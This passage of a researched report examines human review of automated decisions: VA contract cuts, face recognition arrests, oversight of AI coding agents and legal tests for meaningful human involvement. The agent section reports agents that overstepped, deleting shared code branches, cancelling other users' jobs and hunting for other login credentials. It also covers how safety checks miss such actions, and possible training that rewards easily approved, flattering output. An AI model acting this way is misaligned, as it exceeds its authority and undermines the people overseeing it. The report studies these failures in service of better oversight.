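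The department replied that people made the decisions. Its press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, told ProPublica that VA employees review a contract several times before the department cancels or reduces it, asking whether it benefits veterans and uses taxpayers' money well. Lavingia acknowledged that the tool made mistakes but said VA staff later corrected them.

If the department is right, this case differs from the humanities grants. Federal contracts normally let the government end them for its own convenience, and the department's contracting officers have the power to do so. They need only establish that ending a particular contract is in the government's interest. An employee who read the whole contract and knew what the hospital used it for could do that regardless of the tool's output, but not one who saw only the word "munchable" and a value of $34 million.

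The numbers give some support to the department's account. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and the department had cancelled about 600 when GIJN described the case. Democratic staff of a Senate committee later counted 655, according to ProPublica. Even if every cancelled contract came from the tool's list, the department had left about two-thirds of the flagged ones in place. But staff may not have finished going through the list, and keeping most contracts does not show that they cancelled the right ones. GIJN reports that some cancelled contracts covered gene sequencing devices used in developing cancer treatments and tools for improving nursing care.

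Members of Congress could not easily check the cancelled contracts because the VA's lists of them were incomplete and contained errors. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and the use of AI, according to ProPublica.

### Why a face recognition match is only a lead

Under the US Constitution, police officers can arrest someone only if they have *probable cause*, which means facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the person being arrested committed a crime. The Supreme Court has refused to define probable cause as a percentage. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), it upheld the arrest of one of three men in a car that contained cocaine, so the police do not have to show that guilt is close to certain.

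Face recognition software turns a face in an image into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for photographs in a database, and ranks those photographs by similarity. Many systems return the closest faces they can find even if the culprit is not in the database. A similarity score is not the probability that two photographs show the same person.

Suppose a database holds 10 million people, and the software wrongly matches any innocent person one time in a million. A search produces about ten innocent matches. If the thief is in the database and matches, there are about eleven candidates, and each has on average about a 9% chance of being the thief. If the thief is not in the database, every candidate is innocent. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, estimated more roughly in 2020 that the software used by itself would misidentify people about 96% of the time.

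Officers often start with a blurred image from a security camera and do not know how often the software errs on images that poor. A match from a sharp photograph and a small database could be much stronger evidence. Even then, the match would not show that the person was in the city on the day of the crime. Many police departments therefore have rules that treat a match as an investigative lead, a reason to look for evidence about someone.

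The next step is often a photo lineup, in which a witness looks at the suspect's picture among several others. Courts give a witness's choice a lot of weight. In *Ahlers v. Schebil* (1999), the federal appeals court that covers Michigan held that an officer can normally rely on a witness's identification for probable cause, unless there is an apparent reason to think the witness is lying or mistaken.

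Face recognition software selects suspects who look like the culprit, so a witness may pick an innocent suspect because of the resemblance. Suppose a suspect has a 1 in 11 chance of being guilty before the identification, and a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If she picks an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, her choice multiplies the odds of guilt by six and raises the chance to about 38%. If an innocent suspect would closely resemble the culprit, she might pick him 40% of the time. Her choice then multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the chance to about 13%, although the officer sees the same signed identification in both cases.

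### How Detroit police arrested Robert Williams

In October 2018, a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Fifteen months later, the police arrested Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with it. Kashmir Hill reported the case in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (The New York Times, 2020), and Williams's later lawsuit produced more of the records.

| Person | What they had | What they took from someone else |
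|---|---|---|
| State police examiner | A grainy still and a database of 49 million photographs | The shop's video |
| Detroit detective | A report naming Williams as a lead | The examiner's choice of Williams |
| Security contractor | The shop's video and six photographs | The detective's choice of whom to include |
| Magistrate | A written request for a warrant | The match and the contractor's identification |
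| Arresting officers | The warrant | The magistrate's approval |

The examiner ran the search in March 2019. According to Williams's lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), an expired driving licence photo of him was only the ninth most likely match. The examiner still had to choose among the faces, which is hard. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave people lists of similar faces from a passport system. Participants made mistakes on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate than either group.

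The report sent to Detroit carried a warning in capital letters that it was neither a positive identification nor probable cause for an arrest. The detective could have checked where Williams was on the evening of the theft. Williams later worked out that he had been driving home from work and had posted a video from his car.

The detective instead arranged a photo lineup for a woman who worked for the shop's security contractor and had never seen the thief in person. She compared the six photographs with the same video that had supplied the image for the search, and she picked Williams. Her identification therefore repeated the software's comparison by eye, much as the reviewers before the Belgrade bombing repeated one wrong location.

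Williams's lawyers say the warrant request omitted that the witness had only watched the video. If so, the magistrate would have read that a search and a witness both pointed to Williams, with no way to tell that both relied on the same poor image.

Officers arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the image from the shop, he held it beside his face and told them it was not him. One detective then said the computer must have got it wrong. Nobody had compared the image with Williams in person before the arrest, though doing so took only a few seconds.

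### Detroit's new rules and later arrests

For *Arrested by AI* (2025), The Washington Post obtained sufficiently detailed records from 23 police departments and found that 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after a face recognition match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of these arrests broke the departments' own rules. One police report called an uncorroborated match a "100% match".

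The Post also examined eight known wrongful arrests. In most, officers could have ruled the person out through ordinary police work such as checking an alibi, comparing tattoos or following up DNA and fingerprints. The 23 departments were not a random sample, and police seldom disclose using the software, so these figures cannot show what share of matches lead to a wrongful arrest.

Detroit changed its rules in June 2024 to settle Williams's lawsuit, and paid him $300,000. Its officers may no longer arrest someone based only on a face recognition match, or only on a match followed directly by a photo lineup. They need independent and reliable evidence linking a person to the crime before putting that person in a lineup. The department also agreed to train its officers on the risks of face recognition, including the higher error rates for people of colour, and to audit every case since 2017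 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The rule on lineups, which applies only in Detroit, would have stopped the case against Williams while the detective was still handling it. The rule requires evidence that a second look at the same picture cannot provide, so it is harder to satisfy by accident than a warning printed on a report.

Police also skipped the lineup in a case that became public in March 2026. Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, more than a thousand miles away. Local reporters at WDAY found that face recognition had linked her to images of the woman who withdrew the money. A Fargo detective then compared the images with Lipps's licence photo and social media, and wrote that her face, build and hair appeared to match. Fargo police did not question her before the arrest.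 Her bank records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time, and prosecutors dropped the case on Christmas Eve 2025. Fargo's police chief later acknowledged errors.

In January 2026, police in England arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, over a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. The Guardian reported in February that officers held him for almost ten hours after a face recognition match. English law requires reasonable grounds for suspicion to make an arrest, a lower standard than probable cause. Thames Valley Police said officers based the arrest on their own visual assessment after the match. If the officers already knew about the match, their assessment was hardly independent of it.

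### Misconduct, haste and the automated label

One view is that the automated label is incidental and the remedy is to discipline people who break the rules. Officials acted unlawfully and carelessly long before they had this software. Mistaken witnesses contributed to well over half of the US convictions that DNA evidence has since overturned, mostly in cases without face recognition. The detective in Detroit ignored a printed warning. DOGE's employees apparently wanted to cancel nearly everything the endowment had awarded under Biden, and according to McDonald's email, they also hoped to reduce the deficit.

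Haste explains the contract tool fairly well and the humanities grants in part, but it does not explain Williams's arrest. About ten months passed between the match and the arrest, and a phone call would have taken a few minutes. The detective may have had many other cases, but more time for this one would have helped only if he had used it to look for new evidence.

Misconduct is a better explanation, but it doesn't explain how Williams became a suspect. He had no connection with the shop, and no detective would have thought of him. An informant who names the wrong man can do similar damage, but an informant knows only a few hundred people, while a search through 49 million photographs can find a lookalike for almost anyone. A larger database contains more innocent lookalikes, so a lead from it is weaker evidence.

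The label can also change what people see. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to judge how similar pairs of faces were. Some were first told that a computer or a person had already decided whether the two faces belonged to the same person. These decisions shifted the volunteers' judgements just as much whether they supposedly came from a computer or a person. The result supports part of the objection, since a colleague's opinion can mislead an officer just as much. It also casts doubt on visual comparisons like those in Fargo and England, where officers looked at a face after the software had picked it out.

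The chatbot had little effect on which humanities grants were cancelled, because DOGE cancelled nearly all of them. It supplied a written reason for each cancellation, which made a mass cancellation look like 1,400 individual decisions. A clerk with a list of forbidden words could have produced something similar, but more slowly and less convincingly. The written reasons later helped the plaintiffs, who could show the court what officials had asked the chatbot and how little they had read.

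| | Humanities grants | VA contracts | Robert Williams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | More than 1,400 cancelled | More than 2,000 flagged | One lead |
| Time for review | A few weeks for all of them | Unknown | About ten months |
| What the reviewer could see | Short descriptions and chatbot answers | Unknown; the tool read 10,000 characters | The shop's video and a report with a warning |
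| Whether refusal was practical | McDonald had the power but deferred to DOGE | Yes, according to the department | Yes, for the detective and the magistrate |
| Recommendations rejected | Few, if any | Possibly two-thirds or more | None |
| Main effect of the automated output | An appearance of individual reasons | Speed and scale | A suspect whom police would not otherwise have found |

Checking whether officials have the legal power to act usually takes far less work than checking the facts. The question of DOGE's authority to cancel grants had the same answer for all 1,400, and a lawyer could have raised it before anyone used ChatGPT. Probable cause depends on the individual, so police have to check for it again after every face recognition match.

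## People approving the actions and code of AI agents

An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for instance by editing files, running programs or sending messages. Permission prompts present software developers who use agents with dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They have far less time for each decision than the Detroit detective, who had about ten months to check one lead. Most evidence on how people oversee agents comes from programming, which made up nearly half of the agent activity that Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled from customers who build on the company's models.

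### How an agent works and when it needs approval

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers sales tax twice. The agent searches the shop's code, opens the files that mention tax, changes a few lines and runs the tests. It uses the result of each step to choose the next, so if a test fails, it may edit the code again. It stops when the tests pass or when it needs something from the programmer.

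Some of an AI agent's steps could do damage, so the software pauses and shows a permission prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally did this before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). The programmer sees the proposed command and can immediately approve or reject it.

A reviewer may not be able to tell from a command alone whether it is safe. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a similar system at the coding company Cursor. They point out that the safety of a command to run a script depends on what the script contains, and the approval prompt may show only the script's name.

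When the agent finishes, the programmer can submit the work as a *pull request*, a proposed change that colleagues examine before it becomes part of the shared code. People can therefore review an agent's work twice, first action by action and then as finished code.

### Approval fatigue

After many approval prompts, people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this *approval fatigue* and reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show how many dangerous commands people miss, so Anthropic planted some to measure this.

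The 1,053 professional testers hired for one coding study were not told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and they might have been more careful with code they cared about. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic also sells the automated alternative it compared with the testers. Still, a large majority of testers approved a command that was meant to be easy to spot.

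Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Plans come up less often than single commands and are easier to have an opinion about. But a user may reject a sound plan just because she prefers another design, so the rejection rate does not show that people are good at finding errors in plans.

Many users disable some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, almost half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of them had rules broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

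Experienced users also change how they supervise. In its February study, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. The share of turns (stretches of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds each) in which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by stepping in when something needs correcting rather than by approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones.

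Interruptions also don't reliably show that users have caught an error. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting works only if the user is watching and the action can still be undone. Anthropic used its models to estimate that 0.8% of agent actions among its business customers were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. For reversible actions, it may be reasonable to wait and see what happens.

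### An experiment with hidden defects

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without examining it closely. The interviewees checked less when they were in a hurry, when the task was unimportant or when the AI had done well so far. One described scrolling through YouTube while the agent worked. Some knew they were checking less, and one called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others noticed only afterwards, including one who became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

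The researchers then gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each. In every task, a coding agent wrote one function. Its first version was correct in two tasks, contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks in two others, and failed the checks in the remaining two, with a comment explaining the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass the checks before they could submit it, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

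Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed it.

One task shows why checking often did not help. The agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily have exposed the error. A participant who entered a $50 charge and a $50 refund would have seen a balance of $50 instead of zero, but she would still have had to realise that this was wrong.

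| How far participants got with the hidden defects | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. The largest drop was between making any check and making a relevant one. In 23 tasks, participants made only a general check, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five more, they misread the evidence in front of them, as some of the mammography readers may have.

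### Why activity is poor evidence of review

Participants in this experiment did some extra checking in 92% of the hidden-defect tasks but fixed only 39% of the defects. Most of the failures would therefore have looked diligent to an employer using a log of checks to identify careless reviewers. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish success from failure either. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 43% when they failed to fix it. They may have been reading or thinking, which a log records as inactivity.

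Smart glasses tracked where the participants looked, and a watch recorded their heart rate and breathing. Neither set of measurements reliably indicated whether a participant had fixed the defect. On average, people's eyes paused less often during tasks in which they fixed the defect. But among the 16 participants who fixed one hidden defect and missed another, the average number of pauses was higher in the task where they fixed it.

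Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Part of that difference is presumably the time they needed to repair the code after finding the defect. If a company set a minimum review time, reviewers might also just wait for it to pass before approving the code.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat useful for comparing the same person's work across tasks. The same 16 participants rated themselves almost one point more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they succeeded. The ratings were much less useful for comparing different people, since people use such scales differently.

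Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and their success with hidden defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before but interpreted the evidence better, and some had learned to expect a trap. A visible failure seemed to have a similar but shorter effect. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that one correct task is enough to make someone less careful.

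The 39% is not an estimate of how many defects programmers catch at work. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The agent made a mistake in two-thirds of the tasks, which should have made participants more alert. But the tasks were unimportant to them, and one said he would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Real projects are much larger, and today's agents make fewer simple mistakes, so the remaining defects may be harder to find.

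### More code than reviewers can read

Companies have less control over how much attention colleagues give each other's code when the amount of code grows quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (changes added to the shared code) per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal after ten months. By then, it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

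| | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The company's number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because more people were submitting them, while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold. There were therefore about twice as many pull requests per reviewer, an example of decision acceleration. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, 11 had no human review. Afterwards there were 310, of which about 99 had none, so the number of pull requests without human review grew roughly ninefold.

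The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If human reviewers had been stopping many serious defects and nothing had replaced them, that share should have risen. Automated reviewers may have caught the same defects, or many of the human reviews may have caught few serious ones.

But a revert rate does not measure how well reviewers are working. Suppose a company used to make 1,000 changes a year, of which 100 were faulty. Reviewers caught 50 of these, and the company later reverted 20 of the others, or 2% of all changes. It now makes 2,000 changes a year and reverts 40. The agents may have halved the share of faulty changes to 5%, so that 100 are faulty, and reviewers may catch none of them. Or 200 may be faulty and reviewers may catch 20, leaving 180 in the code, most of them still unnoticed. The revert rate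 is 2% in both cases, although reviewers used to catch half of the faulty changes.

Teams also repair many faults with a new change instead of a revert. When He and colleagues looked for such repairs, they found that developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. Their data do not cover security holes, service failures or code that becomes harder to maintain. Reverts also do not measure how well a team understands its own software. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes this understanding as one of the purposes of code review. It also cites a study in which reviewers with AI help found a larger number of minor problems, but not of serious ones.

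The reviewers were no more lenient with AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, the AI-written changes were as likely as the others to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments. The higher volume of changes seems to have reduced review of all code, whether or not AI wrote it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured human review in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests (proposed code changes) that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate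 fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so part of the difference comes from habits these contributors already had.

### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that these problems get worse over time, and summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more information than its user can follow, so the user begins to approve without thinking. Because the agent does the work, the user also loses the skills needed to judge it. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, they may reward output that is easy to approve.

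The claim about attention has the best support. Mitchell and colleagues cite developer interviews and software companies' own accounts of approval fatigue. Anthropic provides stronger evidence because it planted commands and measured what people missed. But the decline in attention occurred within a single session, and a night's sleep might reverse it.

The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is much weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite the Polish endoscopy study, in which a heavier workload may have caused the fall in unaided detection. They also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. The reduced connectivity may show only that people do less mental work when software does some of the writing, not that they could no longer write well without it. Neither study involved people supervising agents.

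Dissanayake and colleagues found no association between how often people used agents and how many hidden defects they missed, which is a modest test of whether using agents wears down the ability to oversee them. People with more Python skill fixed more of the defects: beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. With 36 people in all, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of using agents, and frequent users may have been better programmers to begin with. One of the 12 interviewees did say her coding skills were getting rusty.

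Mitchell and colleagues also draw on interviews in which experienced developers described shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assuming that code was correct because it passed its tests. The hidden defects show that code can pass its tests and still be wrong. But people took shortcuts when reviewing code long before agents existed, so the interviews do not establish that supervising agents made these developers worse reviewers.

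Mitchell and colleagues only predict the effect on training, which they call "potential". They cite research showing that people prefer and trust models that flatter them. Similarly, a developer that counted every approval as a success could train an agent to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. None of the evidence they cite shows that this has happened to a deployed agent. A developer could guard against it by independently checking a sample of approvals before using them in training.

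One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The experiment gives both sides some support. Participants improved after seeing their results, but many programmers never learn which defects they missed.

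A better test would randomly assign programmers to work with or without agents for several months, then ask everyone to find defects in unfamiliar code. A third group could spend those months reviewing colleagues' code. If that group lost as much skill as the people supervising agents, the cause would be a lack of practice writing code, as in Bainbridge's irony of automation, rather than anything particular to agents.

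### Fewer prompts and tighter limits

Instead of more prompts, Mitchell and colleagues propose measures such as limiting what an agent can do without approval, grouping related actions into one review and leaving routine checks to software. Developers of coding agents have moved in the same direction. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a second model checks potentially harmful actions and blocks those it judges too risky. Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps in October.

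Anthropic ran this check on the commands it had planted for the 1,053 testers. The check blocked 937 of the commands, while the testers rejected 143. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so keeping an inattentive person as a second reviewer would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The check does less well on subtler cases. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, and it mistakenly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic said the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Few users seem to review actions that carefully, but an organisation that does could become less safe by relying on the check instead.

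In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent software developer Willison (2026) agrees that constant prompts do not keep people safe. Willison notes that the check still missed 11% of the planted commands and wants outside confirmation of Anthropic's results. Willison would rather run agents without access to anything they could seriously damage.

Such limits work even when nobody is paying attention. An agent without a password for the customer database cannot delete the records, whatever its user approves. Other limits make mistakes reversible. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project folder without a check, because the programmer can review the changes later and restore the old version. But someone has to configure each new tool, and an agent confined to a closed environment can't do tasks that need the internet.

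Fewer prompts can also give a person enough time to judge each one. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day and a programmer needs 30 seconds to judge each. Reviewing them all would take 100 minutes, and she would probably start approving them without checking. If limits and automated checks leave only four actions for her, she can spend five minutes on each and finish in 20. Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's automated check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of conversations in this mode interrupt the user at all. They do not report how well people judge the actions that still reach them. Users may also make omission errors when the check raises no alarm.

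### Approving what belongs to someone else

A programmer who understands a command may not have the right to approve it. The benefits officer could look for a notice letter to see whether she had the power to stop a payment. A permission prompt usually shows what a command will do, but not who has the right to approve it. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agents overstepped, and several involved things that may have belonged to other people.

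| What happened | What the agent tried to do | What the user would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked it to "clean up old branches" | Delete versions of the code from a shared server | Whether colleagues still need them |
| The user asked it to "cancel my job" | Cancel the running job with the most similar name | Who started that job |
| A login failed partway through a task | Search for other login credentials | Who may use them, and for what |

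Anthropic's automated check assesses whether the user authorised an action. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a pull request but had not mentioned overwriting the code's shared history.

People can approve actions they have no right to authorise, so an agent that understands its user's wishes perfectly may still act without proper permission. For example, an engineer may have the password to a live database for emergencies, while company rules require another team's consent for any planned change. If she approves the agent's command to make such a change, the database will accept it because the password is valid, even though the other team has not consented.

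Permission limits can enforce some of these rules. If only a job's owner can cancel it, the system will refuse a command to cancel someone else's job, however similar the names are. For other actions, the software could send the approval request to the person responsible instead of to whoever is using the agent. Some programmers already make this distinction themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to manual review when the work affects other teams.

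In open-source projects, outsiders can propose a change, but the owners decide whether to accept it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5% of the pull requests that people wrote with AI came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Most pull requests written with AI closed without explicit review, and those from contributors with little ownership were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Many owners may have accepted changes without knowing what they contained.

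## How law decides whether a human was really involved

The owner of an open-source project can accept a change without reading it, and usually nobody asks whether that counted as a review. But courts have to decide whether a person was really involved when the law treats automated decisions differently from human ones. The best-known case began when Uber told four drivers that it had closed their accounts for fraud.

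### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Closing the accounts had such effects because it ended the drivers' contracts and their income from the app. The dispute was about whether the decisions to close them were based "solely" on automated processing.

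Uber said that its software used dozens of rules to look for fraud and that two members of a risk team then made the final decision, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case. Under internal protocols, the team was to analyse other facts as well as the software's output. Both employees had to agree, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation and found meaningful human intervention.

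In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for three of the drivers because Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a statement by the group that supported the drivers, quotes the court's finding that Uber had not made clear the qualifications and knowledge of the employees, who worked in Kraków. The court also saw no evidence that these employees had contacted the three drivers. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* adds that there were no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before making a final decision.

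The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, which the court thought made real human involvement plausible. An interview is better evidence than a protocol because the reviewer may learn something from it that the software lacked. But an interviewer who has already decided can hold the interview without reconsidering, so some nominal reviews would pass this test.

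The court found that Uber had failed to show real human involvement in the other three dismissals, not that the Kraków staff had approved them without reading them. A company is therefore in a stronger position if it records what its reviewers examined and how often they cleared a flagged driver than if it can only produce its protocols.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 on a simpler charge. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, reports a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber's software blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings. This happened between 2018 and 2022 and has since stopped, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber has appealed, and Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million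 for automating driver suspensions* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Uber's policies include human reviews. If nobody reviewed a decision, the regulator does not have to judge the quality of the review. The harder cases will come from companies that respond to such fines by hiring people to approve decisions without properly reviewing them.

### When the score is already the decision

One company can also run the software while another employs the human. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied the lender with negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

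Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan. SCHUFA's software did this automatically. On the effects, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. It concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

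Otherwise, the Court reasoned, nobody would have to explain the score. SCHUFA could refuse because it had not made the decision, and the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, even if a bank employee made the final decision.

The judgment does not ban credit scores. Article 22 allows an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

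The judgment leaves open what "draws strongly" means when reviewers are careful. Two banks might each refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Staff at one click through the refusals, while staff at the other read every file and agree with the score 98 times. The second bank could argue that it relies on its own analysis, but a court that looked only at how often the score and the decision match would treat the banks alike. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court started from the German court's description of how lenders behave, so it did not have to decide how to treat careful reviewers.

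It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when one organisation both produces and uses a score, because the Court was concerned about a gap between two companies. The EDPS recommends a broader approach, though not as an interpretation of the law. Wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS says the organisation should presume that the system is deciding by itself and add effective oversight.

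### The EU, UK and California tests

One can judge whether a human was really involved by asking what the reviewer knew, whether they analysed the case, and whether they had the power to change the result. EU, UK and California law differ in how clearly they require each of these.

The GDPR does not define human involvement, but in their guidelines European regulators expect a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. They also warn organisations against "fabricating human involvement" to escape Article 22. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the example of a manager who receives an alert about an underperforming employee. The manager sees at once that the system has flagged the wrong person and has the formal power to correct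 the result, but has never learned how.

In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with a new test that came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act does not mention the reviewer's knowledge, analysis or power, but a minister can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

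The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have looked at the case but never did.

California's rules explicitly cover all three elements. Regulations that the California Privacy Protection Agency completed in 2025 require a reviewer to know how to interpret and use the software's output, to analyse it together with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. The rules apply to businesses that make significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare. Businesses that already use such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

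| | EU (GDPR and guidelines) | UK (2025 Act) | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Reviewer must be competent | Not specified | Must know how to interpret and use the output |
| Actual analysis | Must consider all relevant data | Involvement must be "meaningful"; profiling counts | Must analyse the output and other relevant information |
| Power to change the result | Required | Not specified | Required |
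| Minimum time | None | None | None |
| If the review fails the test | Decision unlawful unless an exception applies | Decision usually lawful with safeguards | Business must meet notice, access and opt-out or appeal duties |

The last row affects how much an organisation gains by pretending that a human was involved. In the EU, that pretence may be the only thing keeping a decision lawful. A British company can usually let software decide if it tells people about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records. The European Commission proposed loosening the EU's rule in November 2025, according to PPC Land.

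Passing the test does not end an organisation's duties. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for local government in London, notes that even when Article 22 does not apply, public bodies may have to, under other laws, review decisions and be open about them. State laws on insurance denials can also require a doctor's review, whether or not a privacy law does.

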